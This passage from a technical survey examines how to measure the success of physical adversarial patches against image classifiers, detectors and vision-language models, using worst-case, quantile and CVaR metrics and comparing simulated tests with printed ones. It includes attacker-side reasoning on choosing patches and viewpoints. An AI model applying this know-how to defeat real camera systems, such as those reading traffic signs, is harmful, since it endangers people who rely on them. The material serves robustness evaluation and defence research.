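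Engstrom and colleagues also combined rotations and shifts with faint changes to the pixels, and found that the losses in accuracy roughly added up. This suggests that a good choice of viewpoint would add to the effect of a patch, although a patch is confined to one area and far more visible. Protecting a classifier against one of the two attacks they had combined did not protect it against the other. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist pixel changes was still only 6.02% accurate under a grid search over rotations and shifts.

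An attacker who knows the viewing condition in advance can also design the object for it, as in the known-angle radar simulations of Lemeire and colleagues. Min-max optimisation would probably be a poor choice for such an attacker, because it gives up success in easy conditions to raise it in hard ones.

### Random and chosen shifts in newer models

Image models have improved a great deal since 2017, but chosen transformations still do more damage than random ones. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, defined a separate measure for each. In their notation, $f(I)$ is the model's output for image $I$, and $T(I,\Delta)$ is the image after a shift of $\Delta$:

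$$\text{consistency}=\mathbb{E}_{I,\Delta}\big[f(I)=f(T(I,\Delta))\big]$$

$$\text{adversarial robustness}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\min_{\Delta}\big(f(I)=f(T(I,\Delta))\big)\Big]$$

The expression in brackets is 1 if the output stays the same and 0 if it changes. Consistency averages this over random shifts, while adversarial robustness requires the output to stay the same under every allowed shift. The minimum here is the worst case for the defender, because a value of 1 means the model succeeded, not the attacker.

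Shifman and Weiss simulated a slight turn of the camera by shifting the crop taken from a larger picture, and used only pictures in which the object stayed fully visible. For DINOv2, a large image model that learned its features without labels, a random shift of up to one pixel changed the predicted class 2.40% of the time, while a shift chosen to change the class succeeded for 6.55% of pictures. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the rates rose to 4.13% and 15.84%. The wider range added less than 2 points to the random rate but more than 9 to the chosen one.

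They also propose a defence with a proven bound. It scores every smaller crop of the incoming picture with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the model. After a small shift, the same crop usually wins, so the model receives exactly the same pixels. If the picture is $n$ pixels wide, the crop is $k$ pixels wide, and every crop position is equally likely to win, the chance that an attacker can change the output with a shift of up to $\Delta$ pixels is at most

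$$1-\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2.$$

For the sizes used, 224 and 140 pixels, this guarantees at least 91% robustness to one-pixel shifts but only 42% to nine-pixel shifts. Measured robustness was much higher. With one version of the defence, DINOv2's label stayed the same under every shift of up to nine pixels for 89.88% of pictures, up from 84.16%, while its accuracy fell by about 1.5 points.

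*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) reports both the share of altered pictures that changed a vision-language model's answer and the share of original pictures for which at least one alteration changed it. With sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels, GPT-4o changed its answer for 8% of the shifted pictures, but 19% of the originals had at least one shift that changed it. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 7% and 17%. A changed answer isn't always an error, since the first answer may have been wrong.

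Newer models have replaced both of these, but larger size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters changed its answers about as often as, or more often than, a 2-billion version under several kinds of alteration. Rotation caused the most changes.

### What a finite test can miss

If a tester scores only some of the conditions in the family, the lowest result can't be below the true minimum, and the highest can't be above the true maximum. Any error therefore overstates success under every condition, which is the minimum, and understates success under the chosen condition, which is the maximum.

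If an attack fails in a share $q$ of conditions, $n$ independent random draws miss all the failures with probability $(1-q)^n$. If it fails in 1% of conditions, 100 draws miss all the failures 37% of the time, and a tester needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same applies to a defender looking for a condition in which a patch works. If the patch works only within a one-degree range of a full circle, 100 random angles miss that range about 76% of the time, and photographs at regular five-degree steps miss it 80% of the time.

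Estimating a rate for each cell adds a second error, which can be in the opposite direction. With only a few photographs per cell, the highest observed rate is partly due to luck. Patch B's true rates never exceed 0.75, but if a tester took 20 independent photographs in each of its five cells, the highest observed rate would be 0.83 on average. The lowest observed rate is too low on average for the same reason. Taking new photographs in the chosen cell removes this bias, as new photographs also do for a version picked by its test score, but it doesn't account for conditions the test never covered.

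The highest and lowest true rates also depend on the size of the cells. Splitting a cell in two never lowers the highest rate or raises the lowest, so two patches should be compared on the same cells.

Over a wide continuous family, success under every condition can become useless as a measure. A camera that looks at a flat patch from exactly 90 degrees to the side can't see the pattern, so if the family includes that angle, every flat patch scores zero, whether it works across 130 degrees or only 10. The maximum, which counts success under at least one condition, has the opposite problem, because almost any patch that works at all will pass if the family is wide enough. An attacker can reasonably leave out angles at which the object doesn't need to work, but a defender shouldn't ignore a rare position if an attacker could choose to stand there.

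For digital transformations, one can combine a search with an estimate of how much worse the untested points could be. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a program called GeoRobust, which divides the range of rotations, shifts and scales into boxes, tests the centre of each, and keeps subdividing the boxes that are large or look promising for the attacker. It then uses the steepest change measured between tested points to estimate how far the classifier's margin could fall inside a box.

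The resulting range can be wide. For ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, accuracy was 54.00% under the worst transformations that GeoRobust found, and the estimated lower limit was 31.12%. For a large BEiT model, the figures were closer, at 65.60% and 58.20%. The lower limit is not strictly guaranteed, because the margin could change more steeply between two tested points than in any of the program's measurements.

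A reliable search also takes many more steps as the number of things that can vary increases. According to the paper's convergence bound, the number of steps needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the true worst value can grow like $(1/\varepsilon)^n$ for $n$ parameters. Halving the error may therefore take twice as many steps with one parameter and 16 times as many with four. GeoRobust needed only about 4.5 seconds per picture for four parameters, but a physical test that varies distance, two angles and light needs a new photograph for each step.

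Strict guarantees over a continuous range exist for small problems. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) computes limits on every pixel that provably hold for all rotations, scalings, shears and shifts within a given range. It reports results only on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The guarantee covers transformations calculated from a digital picture, so it doesn't extend to the changes that a printer, lamp or camera lens makes to a real object.

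## What do quantile metrics and tail averages add?

Quantile metrics and tail averages are a compromise between the mean and the minimum. They measure how well an attack does in most conditions, or in a bad share of them. A quantile metric gives the level of success that an attack reaches in a stated share of conditions or objects, such as 80%. It contains almost no information when applied to single photographs, because each photograph scores 0 or 1. The level reached in 80% of conditions is then 1 if the attack works in at least 80% of them and 0 otherwise. Patches A and B, with expected success rates of 0.78 and 0.71, both score 0, while a patch that worked in 81% of conditions would score 1, the same as a patch that never failed.

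### Margins, cells and objects

One remedy is to score each condition by the classifier's margin, which for a targeted attack is the target label's score minus the highest score for any other label. The attack works when the margin is positive. If the margin is well above zero in 80% of conditions, the attack may still work in those conditions despite a poor print or a dim lamp. For a disappearance attack, the tester can subtract the highest confidence of any acceptable box from the detection threshold. Different models score on different scales, so margins are best for comparing patches on one model. The tester can't compute margins if the system returns only a label, or a box without a confidence score.

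A tester can instead take the quantile of the per-cell success rates. In 80% of cells, Patch A reaches at least 0.90 and Patch B at least 0.70, so Patch A looks much stronger. But Patch A's rate in the remaining cell is 0.10, and it could fall to zero or rise to 0.90 without changing this result. The result also depends heavily on the stated share. With five equal cells, any share above 80% includes all five, and the level drops to 0.10 for Patch A but only to 0.65 for Patch B.

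The quantile over objects distinguishes two possible explanations for the earlier example, in which ten printed objects worked in 90 of 100 photographs. If nine objects always worked and one never did, 90% of the objects reach a success rate of 1.00. If each object failed under just one condition, 90% of them reach only 0.90. The quantile over conditions then shows whether that condition was the same for every object. If it was, 90% of conditions reach a success rate of 1.00. If it was different for each object, 90% of conditions reach only 0.90.

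### Averaging over the worst share

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from portfolio management, takes in the part that a quantile leaves out. It is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of the conditions. If $Q(u)$ is the success rate that the worst share $u$ of conditions doesn't exceed, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha Q(u)\,du.$$

The worst 40% of conditions are the two lowest cells, so Patch A gets $(0.90+0.10)/2=0.50$ and Patch B gets $(0.70+0.65)/2=0.675$. Patch B is therefore ahead on the average over the worst 40%, although Patch A is ahead on the 80% quantile. If $\alpha$ falls partway through a cell, only that part of the cell counts. At 30%, for example, the average includes all of Patch A's cell 5 and half of its cell 4, which gives 0.37.

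"Worst" here means worst for the attacker. A defender would instead average over the conditions in which the attack works best. Over the top 40% of cells, that average is 0.975 for Patch A and 0.75 for Patch B. A report of CVaR should always state which tail it uses.

Real patches can differ just as sharply. In Lennon and colleagues' roll experiment, the average over the worst 40% of angles would be about zero for the patches trained only upright and at least 0.40 for those trained on every rotation. However, a road sign is seldom seen at those angles.

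### How far use may depart from the test

CVaR has a second reading, its dual form, which makes it easier to choose $\alpha$. Suppose that a site differs from the test only in how often each cell occurs. Let $w_i$ be the share of cell $i$ in the test, $w'_i$ its share at the site, and $s_i$ the success rate there. If no cell is more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely at the site as in the test, the lowest expected success rate the patch can have at the site is

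$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{w'}\sum_i w'_i s_i,\qquad 0\le w'_i\le\frac{w_i}{\alpha},\quad \sum_i w'_i=1.$$

The average reaches this minimum when the cell with the lowest success rate gets as much weight as the limit allows, then the next lowest, and so on until the weights add up to 1. Moving weight from these cells to one with a higher success rate would raise the average. Each chosen cell gets $1/\alpha$ times its original weight, so the weights add up to 1 when the chosen cells make up a share $\alpha$ of the test. The minimum is therefore the plain average over the worst share $\alpha$, which is the first definition.

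| $\alpha$ | Limit on any cell's increase | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No increase | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 times | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 0.50 | 0.675 |
| 0.2 | 5 times | 0.10 | 0.65 |

At $\alpha=1$, the site's mix of conditions must match the test's exactly, and CVaR is the mean. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the site may consist entirely of the worst condition, and CVaR approaches the minimum. With five equal cells, CVaR reaches the minimum at $\alpha=0.2$. The choice between the mean, a tail average and the worst case is therefore a choice of how much the conditions of use may differ from those of the test. The ranking of these two patches flips at $\alpha=0.7$, so Patch A is still the better choice of attack for someone who expects a cell to become at most 1.2 times as likely, while Patch B is better for someone who wants a guarantee that holds even if a cell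 becomes twice as likely.

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) apply the same mathematics to groups of people. They measure a model's average loss in the worst group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, and suggest basing $\alpha$ on the smallest group that matters. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5%, so they used 5%. Someone testing patches could likewise base $\alpha$ on the rarest camera position that a site might rely on.

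When there is no obvious choice of $\alpha$, Li and colleagues propose setting an acceptable level of performance and finding the smallest $\alpha$ at which the model still meets it. If an attacker needs a success rate of at least 0.60, Patch A meets that down to $\alpha=0.51$, which means it still succeeds often enough as long as no cell becomes more than about 1.9 times as likely. Patch B meets it under any weights. If the attacker needs 0.70, the limits are 1.39 times for Patch A and 1.25 times for Patch B, so Patch A can now withstand the larger change.

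For yes-or-no outcomes with mean $p$, CVaR has a simple formula. The failures make up a share $1-p$ of the test, and a site can raise that to at most $(1-p)/\alpha$, so the lowest possible success rate is

$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{1-p}{\alpha}\right).$$

An attack that works in 95% of test conditions will work at least 75% of the time at any site where no condition is more than five times as likely as in the test. This guarantee is useful, but it is calculated from the mean alone, so at a fixed $\alpha$ it can never rank a patch with a lower mean above one with a higher mean.

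The ranking of the two patches can therefore depend on whether the tester takes the tail over single photographs or over cells. At $\alpha=0.4$, the formula for single photographs gives 0.45 for Patch A and 0.275 for Patch B, while the tail averages over cells are 0.50 and 0.675. When the tail consists of photographs, the imagined site can over-represent exactly those in which the patch failed, even if they differ from the successes only by camera noise. When it consists of cells, the site can differ in how often people stand at a steep angle, but it can't over-represent the failures within a cell. Cells are usually more realistic, provided that conditions within each one are similar.

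Even a reweighting of cells can be unrealistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives a medical example in which, in the worst case, doctors become less likely to order a test for sick patients and more likely to order it for healthy ones. In a patch test, the worst weights might similarly put most close views at night and most distant views in daylight, although the site's cameras run day and night.

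Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, deal with part of this problem by holding some variables fixed. When they tested a diagnostic model and let every patient characteristic shift, the worst case had a very different age distribution. But when they held patient characteristics fixed and let only doctors' decisions to order tests shift, the age distribution stayed the same. Someone testing patches could likewise keep the distances that a corridor allows and let only the light vary. As with the mean, reweighting can't cover conditions missing from the test, a limit that Subbaswamy and colleagues also point out.

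### Robustness to most perturbations

Research on classifiers has a similar measure, which takes the defender's side. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, call a classifier *probabilistically robust* on a picture if it gives the right label under most random perturbations, though not necessarily all of them. For a picture $x$ with true label $y$, a random perturbation $\delta$ and a tolerance $\rho$, the condition is

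$$P_\delta\big[h(x+\delta)=y\big]\ge 1-\rho,$$

where $h$ is the classifier. The score $\text{ProbAcc}(\rho)$ is the share of pictures that meet it. This is a quantile metric over objects with the level fixed, at 99% for $\rho=0.01$, and the share reported.

The score is hard to use directly in training because a tiny change to the classifier usually leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't indicate which changes would improve the classifier. Robey and colleagues therefore replace the quantile of the loss with its CVaR, the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile. Convexity makes it easier to minimise. For each picture, the program draws a set of random perturbations and computes the classifier's loss on each. It then takes a few small steps to find a threshold that only about a share $\rho$ of the losses exceed, and adjusts the classifier to reduce the average excess over that threshold, so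 only the worst draws influence the update.

They tested this on small pictures, adding uniform random noise to every pixel. On CIFAR-10, the noise changed each pixel by at most 3% of its range. The classifier trained with CVaR met the 99% standard, meaning it withstood 99% of the noise, on 88.55% of pictures, compared with 79.17% for ordinary training and 82.90% for the best rival method. It also kept 93.82% accuracy on pictures without noise, close to the 94.38% of ordinary training. But when an attacker searched for the most harmful noise within the same limits, its accuracy fell to 0.71%.

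The paper's theory helps explain this. For linear classifiers that separate two bell-shaped clusters of data, the accuracy lost by requiring robustness to any fixed share of perturbations below 100% shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, while the accuracy lost by requiring full robustness doesn't vanish. Random noise in thousands of pixels rarely lines up with the one harmful direction. Viewing conditions have only a few dimensions, such as distance, two angles and light, so it seems unwise to expect robustness to most of them to sacrifice as little accuracy.

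*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) compares training methods on this kind of robustness. It covers 229 models, spanning 13 training methods, ten architectures and seven image datasets. The researchers drew 100 random perturbations for each test image and also ran several attacks that search for harmful noise, including the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack.

The table gives percentages for ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training searches for harmful noise at each step and trains the classifier on what it finds. PGD and KL-PGD are versions that search with different loss functions, and AT-PR searches for harmful noise surrounded by the largest region of other harmful noise. Zhang and colleagues compute ProbAcc only over pictures that the classifier labels correctly without noise. The last column multiplies their ProbAcc by the accuracy without noise, which gives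 roughly the share of all pictures that pass.

| Training | Correct without noise | Correct under C&W | ProbAcc(0.01) | Share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.00 | 89.82 | 85.2 |
| Random noise | 94.17 | 0.02 | 94.90 | 89.4 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 0.00 | 92.56 | 83.2 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 83.83 | 49.18 | 98.01 | 82.2 |
| Adversarial, KL-PGD | 87.55 | 47.06 | 98.14 | 85.9 |
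| AT-PR | 86.35 | 47.39 | 98.24 | 84.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to random noise "for free", and cautiously suggest there may be little practical need for methods that target only random noise. The last column weakens that conclusion for noise of the strength used in training. Adversarial training makes the classifier mislabel more pictures to begin with, and when those count as failures, simple training on random noise does best. The conclusion is better supported for stronger noise. With noise nearly four times as strong, the classifier trained on random noise kept the right label 70.48% of the time and the PGD version 94.85%, again counting only pictures that each had labelled correctly. The difference in initial accuracy is too small to explain that gap.

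The two studies also disagree about CVaR training. Robey and colleagues found it about 9 percentage points better than training on random noise, while in *PRBench* it is about 6 points worse over all pictures. Zhang and colleagues suspect an inconsistency in how the earlier code handled pictures that the classifier got wrong without noise. A different denominator can't explain the whole disagreement, because CVaR still does worse in the last column, which counts all pictures. CVaR's accuracy without noise was also about 4 points lower in *PRBench*, so the method may be sensitive to how it is trained. Each pass through the training data took 61 seconds with CVaR, compared with 3 for random noise and 30 for PGD.

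With 100 draws per picture, the 99% standard is also hard to check. If the classifier errs on 2% of the possible noise draws for a picture, twice the rate the standard allows, a sample of 100 draws will still contain at most one error about 40% of the time.

All these experiments add random noise to pixels rather than changing the distance, angle or lighting of a real object, so they don't show which training method would protect a camera system against a printed patch. The definition is easy to adapt by replacing the noise with conditions drawn from a transformation distribution. Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), also has a chapter on minimising a quantile of the risk over whole domains, which is closer to a quantile over cells.

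### What a run of successes supports

If an attack works in 95% of conditions, the chance that 59 independent random tests all succeed is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. So 59 successes in a row support the claim that the attack works in at least 95% of conditions, at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, 14 successes in a row support a claim of at least 80%, 29 support at least 90%, and 299 support at least 99%. If one test fails, supporting the 95% claim takes 93 tests in total.

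No number of successes can support the claim that an attack works in *all* conditions. An attack that failed in one condition in a million would almost certainly pass a test with 299 draws. The conditions must also be drawn independently from the distribution the claim refers to, so 59 neighbouring video frames don't count as 59 draws.

An attack's true success rate must be well above the claimed level for it to have a good chance of passing. An attack that works in 99% of conditions has only a 55% chance of succeeding 59 times in a row. Failing a test for "at least 95%" is therefore weak evidence that the attack works in less than 95% of conditions.

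Measuring the margin in each photograph gives more information than recording only whether the attack succeeded. With 59 independent observations, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of conditions have a margin no lower than the lowest one observed. This holds even if the lowest margin is negative, so the tester also learns how narrowly the attack failed.

Formal verification can support a claim about every condition in a range, but the range is usually tiny. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) checks classifiers against the distortions that camera movement produces in images of a flat surface. For a classifier used to tell pilots whether a runway is visible, the method certified 16% of test images against camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres, and only 1% against rotations of up to 1 degree. The classifier may also be robust on some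 of the remaining images, because the method relies on approximations that get looser as the movement grows.

### When the tail holds few photographs

A tail average needs more data than a mean because most of the photographs fall outside the tail. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that, even without privacy requirements, the error in estimating CVaR for outcomes between 0 and 1 is of order $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$ in the hardest cases, as if the sample had only $n\alpha$ observations. One observation can move the estimate by up to $1/(n\alpha)$, so with 100 photographs and $\alpha=0.1$, a single photograph can move it by up to 10 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the mean.

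Estimates of CVaR can have large errors when outcomes are yes-or-no. If an attack works in 95% of conditions, its CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 0.50. With 100 independent photographs, the 95% margin of error is about ±4 percentage points for the mean but about ±43 for CVaR, because calculating CVaR here means dividing any error in the mean by $\alpha$.

Averaging only the worst 5% of outcomes raises the standard error much less when outcomes vary smoothly, as margins often do. *The Axiomatic Trader*, a 2026 paper on investment systems, calculates that the standard error is then about 2.5 times that of the overall mean, compared with 20 times for yes-or-no outcomes. This is a good reason to record margins when the model provides them. But an average margin isn't a success rate, and a few strongly negative values can pull it down even if the attack works in most of the tail.

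*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) identifies another source of instability in the threshold where the tail begins. If almost no outcomes lie near the threshold, an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make it jump. Patch A has such a gap between 0.10 and 0.90. If cell 5 grows from 19% to 21% of the test, the level reached in 80% of conditions drops from 0.90 to 0.10. The average over the worst 20% (CVaR) drops only from 0.14 to 0.10, so for success rates, a jump in the threshold changes the quantile more than it changes CVaR.

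Mulumudi and colleagues also prove that a single observation can change which of two options has the better estimated CVaR, even when one is truly better and the sample is large. Their proof assumes losses with no upper limit, such as financial losses, so it doesn't apply directly to success rates. Small tests have a similar problem, though. In the example with 100 photographs, if two patches differ by less than 10 points, one photograph may be enough to reverse their order. The researchers' results for dependent data confirm that dependence between observations makes the problem worse.

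Like the lowest observed rate, a tail average over cells is biased by luck. With 20 photographs in each of Patch B's cells, the average over the two lowest observed rates would be about 0.62, while the true figure is 0.675. Li and colleagues and Subbaswamy and colleagues both propose estimators that find the difficult groups in one part of the data, measure performance in another and correct for errors in the first step. Li and colleagues argue, however, that Subbaswamy and colleagues' correction doesn't fully work.

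More photographs help most in cells that can affect the result. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, a September 2026 paper about sequences of decisions, derives a rule for dividing a sampling budget this way. For Patch A's worst 40%, more photographs of cell 5 would help, but more of cell 1 would help little once a pilot has shown that its rate is high. The analysis assumes that the tail's boundary falls inside a group of equal outcomes, so that small errors don't move it. With five equal cells, $\alpha=0.4$ puts Patch A's boundary exactly between two cells with different rates, so a share of 30% or 50% would be safer.

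## How well do simulated conditions reproduce success on real objects?

Few testers can print an object and photograph it under thousands of conditions, so they simulate most or all of the views. Any error in the simulated success rates carries over into every summary calculated from them, including the mean, the extremes and the tail average.

Let $\hat s_i$ be the simulated success rate in cell $i$, $s_i$ the rate for the printed object, and $w_i$ the weight of the cell. The error in the expected success rate is

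$$\sum_i w_i(\hat s_i-s_i),$$

so a cell where the simulated rate is too high can cancel one where it is too low. If no cell is wrong by more than 5 percentage points, then the mean, the lowest and highest cells, the quantile over cells and CVaR are all within 5 points of the truth. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a simulation of Patch A swaps the rates of cells 1 and 5. With equal weights, every one of these summaries is exactly right, but an attacker who trusts the simulation will stand in cell 5, where the real patch works only 10% of the time.

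The direction of a simulation's error also matters. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of how simulated driving tests differ from reality. They distinguish false confidence, where a simulation misses failures that happen in reality, from false alarms, where it produces failures that don't. A defender gets false confidence from a simulated attack success rate that is too low and a false alarm from one that is too high. Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn that adding real-world content to a simulation doesn't by itself make its results match those of a physical test.

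### Four sources of conditions

The easiest method is to take a flat picture of the patch, warp and brighten it by formula, and paste it into an image, as Lennon and colleagues and Liang and colleagues did. A driving simulator builds the street, the vehicles and the camera from computer models. A tester can also start from real photographs, estimate the object's angle and lighting in each one, and draw the patch to match. A program can also combine many photographs of one place into a 3D reconstruction, attach the patch to an object in it, and render the scene from new positions.

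| Source | What comes from the real world | What the tester can change |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted flat patch | Usually the background | Position, size, rotation, brightness |
| Driving simulator | Little or nothing | Weather, sun, distance, angle, camera |
| Photograph with fitted patch | Everything except the patch | The patch, but not the view |
| 3D reconstruction | The place and the object | Camera position and lens, but usually not the light |

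None of the four simulates printing unless the tester adds a model of a printer. Printing can have a large effect. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but the same patches printed as stickers lowered it only to 0.90. Measured by the drop in average confidence, which isn't a success rate, the printed patches had less than a quarter of the digital effect. The paper attributes the difference to changed colours and camera noise.

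### Geometry is easier to imitate than light

*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) compared a printed patch with its digital copy in one indoor scene that contained a bottle, a cup, a tennis racket and a few other objects. The patch was meant to suppress detections without covering any object. The two versions responded similarly to rotation. Both worked up to about 40 degrees around two axes and stopped working beyond about 20 degrees around the third, although the digital copy had the stronger effect.

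Changes in light produced larger differences. The researchers fixed the camera's exposure and raised the room light until parts of the image turned pure white. The printed patch then lost its effect entirely, while the digital copy worked about equally well at every brightness. They also lit the scene with a coloured lamp and trained a small neural network to find the digital colour settings that best matched the photographs. In one example, the detector's average precision was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 under the best digital match. Lower precision means a more effective patch, so the digital test overstated how well the patch worked.

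This test used a single scene and an old detector, YOLOv3, so the size of the gap won't carry over to other tests. But it shows that a simulated picture can match the measured brightness or hue and still give the wrong result.

### Real photographs with fitted geometry and light

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs. For each sign, a program finds the outline and reference points, such as the corners of an octagon, and uses these points to calculate the perspective transform that lays a flat patch on the sign at the correct angle. The researchers checked the results by eye and corrected the mistakes.

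The program also adjusts the patch to the light on the sign. If $P$ is a pixel value in the digital patch, the value in the photograph is

$$P_{\text{relit}}=\alpha P+\beta.$$

It sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so that the darkest possible patch colour becomes the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values and the lightest becomes the 80th. A white part of the patch therefore turns dark grey on a sign in deep shadow.

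To test how realistic these formulas are, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in four scenes each, with and without a printed patch. They then drew the patch digitally onto the photographs of the bare signs and compared the results with the photographs of the printed patch. The full perspective transform placed the corners more accurately than shifting and scaling alone, with an average error of 1.13 against 1.72. The test compared positions and colours, but not detector outputs. REAP is digital, so its success rates are not rates for printed objects.

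For comparison, the researchers built a simpler test of a common kind, in which they rotated one clean picture of each sign type by up to 15 degrees and pasted it at random places on street scenes. The table shows success rates in percent for a 10-by-10-inch patch. An attack succeeded if the detector found the sign without the patch but missed or mislabeled it with the patch. REAP-S is a version of the benchmark that sorts the signs into 11 classes by shape and size.

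| Detector | Simple test | REAP-S |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 | 39.2 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 | 38.9 |
| DINO | 56.9 | 28.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9 | 5.1 |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4 | 12.7 |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6 | 0.1 |

The simple test gave the higher success rate for every detector at each of the three patch sizes, by an average of 36 points over the 18 comparisons. Subtracting a constant wouldn't correct for this, because the gap differs between detectors. In the simple test, adversarially trained YOLOF looks as vulnerable as ordinary Faster R-CNN, but on REAP-S the patch succeeds only a third as often against YOLOF as against Faster R-CNN.

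Hingun and colleagues conclude that success in the simple test doesn't predict success on REAP. Their strongest evidence is that they found no clear relationship between the two rates across the 11 classes of sign. The simple test was still somewhat useful, since it correctly ranked adversarially trained DINO last among the detectors, and larger patches did better in both tests.

The viewing conditions explain only part of the gap, because the patches also differed. The researchers designed the patches for the simple test on the synthetic signs, and those for REAP-S on 50 real photographs per class. A cleaner experiment would score the same patches in both tests. Within REAP, the researchers isolated the effect of light by removing the lighting formula, which raised the success rate by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the geometry had a smaller effect. This fits the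 indoor experiment of Schack and colleagues, where light also caused the larger errors.

The full REAP benchmark, which has 100 classes of sign, also gave low rates for small patches. The 10-inch patch raised undefended detectors' miss rate by 11 to 18 percentage points, and two patches of 10 by 20 inches raised it by 46 to 54. Hingun and colleagues infer that patches may be less dangerous than people had believed. That is reasonable for the average over ordinary street photographs, but each sign appears from only one viewpoint, so REAP can't be used to test whether a patch that hides a particular sign from 30 metres would also hide it from 10.

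### What a driving simulator can control

In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the driving simulator CARLA to compare 23 published attacks on 48 object detectors. In the main test, they rendered 7,200 images per attack, showing three objects in ten kinds of weather, from two heights, eight directions and five distances, at three places on the map. For the two controls, they rendered the same views with no pattern on the object and with random noise on it.

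Simulation makes comparisons between attacks fairer because it can show each attack in identical views. Two teams can't photograph printed patches in exactly the same light and from exactly the same position, so a difference in success may come from those conditions. In the simulator, any difference must come from the attacks themselves. The tester can also change one thing at a time. For example, the detector CornerNet found 87% of simulated people without a pattern, 81% when the pattern AdvTexture covered part of the body, and 74% when it covered the whole body.

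In a smaller test on cars, YOLOv3's detection score fell from 86 to 66 with random noise on the car as a control, and to 23 with an attack called ACTIVE. The unoptimised noise therefore produced a drop about a third as large as the attack did.

Most attacks on people reduced recall, the share of objects that a detector finds, by less than 20%. Sometimes adding the pattern increased the number of people a detector found. Lian and colleagues suggest that flat patches work poorly when the viewpoint changes. They also note that many of the detectors are newer and more robust than those the attacks were designed for. A low benchmark score can result from either cause or from an error in the simulation, and the benchmark alone can't distinguish between these causes.

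The overall score also depends on the grid, which gives each kind of weather a tenth of the images, whatever the climate at a real site. When Lian and colleagues removed rain, snow, fog, darkness and distant views, the attacks became much stronger, and the detection scores for cars came within 2 points of published ones. This suggests that they implemented the attacks correctly, but establishing how a printed pattern would perform on a real car requires matched photographs.

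Lian and colleagues offer some evidence that their simulated images look realistic. They ask readers to pick out the simulated pictures from a set in which every picture is simulated. But a person and a detector may respond to different details, so a simulation that looks realistic to people can still give the wrong success rate.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) compares the effects of the same image perturbations on a simulated and a physical robot. The simulation caught 67% of the perturbations that made the physical robot fail and missed the other 28. The robot had to follow a course, not detect patched objects, so the 67% can't serve as an estimate for patches.

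### A reconstruction checked against printed patches

Yuan and Zhang's AdvScene includes the check that REAP and PADetBench lack. It has a separate scene for each of its seven objects (three traffic signs and four everyday items, such as a laptop), with about 305 images per scene.

They first photographed each scene without a patch and reconstructed it with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as small, blurred ellipsoids, each with its own position, size, colour and opacity. To make an image, the program projects the ellipsoids onto the camera's view and blends them. The researchers then chose one view, the *anchor view*, and designed a patch to make a classifier output a chosen wrong label for images from that view.

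Adding the patch to the reconstruction is difficult because the program has a picture of the patch from only one viewpoint. Many arrangements of ellipsoids, such as a coloured film floating in front of the sign, would match that picture but look wrong from the side. AdvScene recolours the ellipsoids already on the object's surface and adds new ones for fine detail. It keeps the new ones close to a plane fitted to that surface, and penalises any change outside the patch, both in the anchor view and in other views.

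Separately, the researchers printed the same patch, attached it to the real object and photographed it from many positions. They estimated the camera's position for each photograph and rendered the reconstruction from there. As a baseline, they warped the flat patch to match each view and pasted it onto a render of the clean scene. The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier output the chosen label.

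| Distance | Angle off the front | Printed patch | Pasted patch | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57 | 50.02 | 58.55 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22 | 57.66 | 31.71 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19 | 59.85 | 0.00 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71 | 44.47 | 63.74 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96 | 47.19 | 53.40 |
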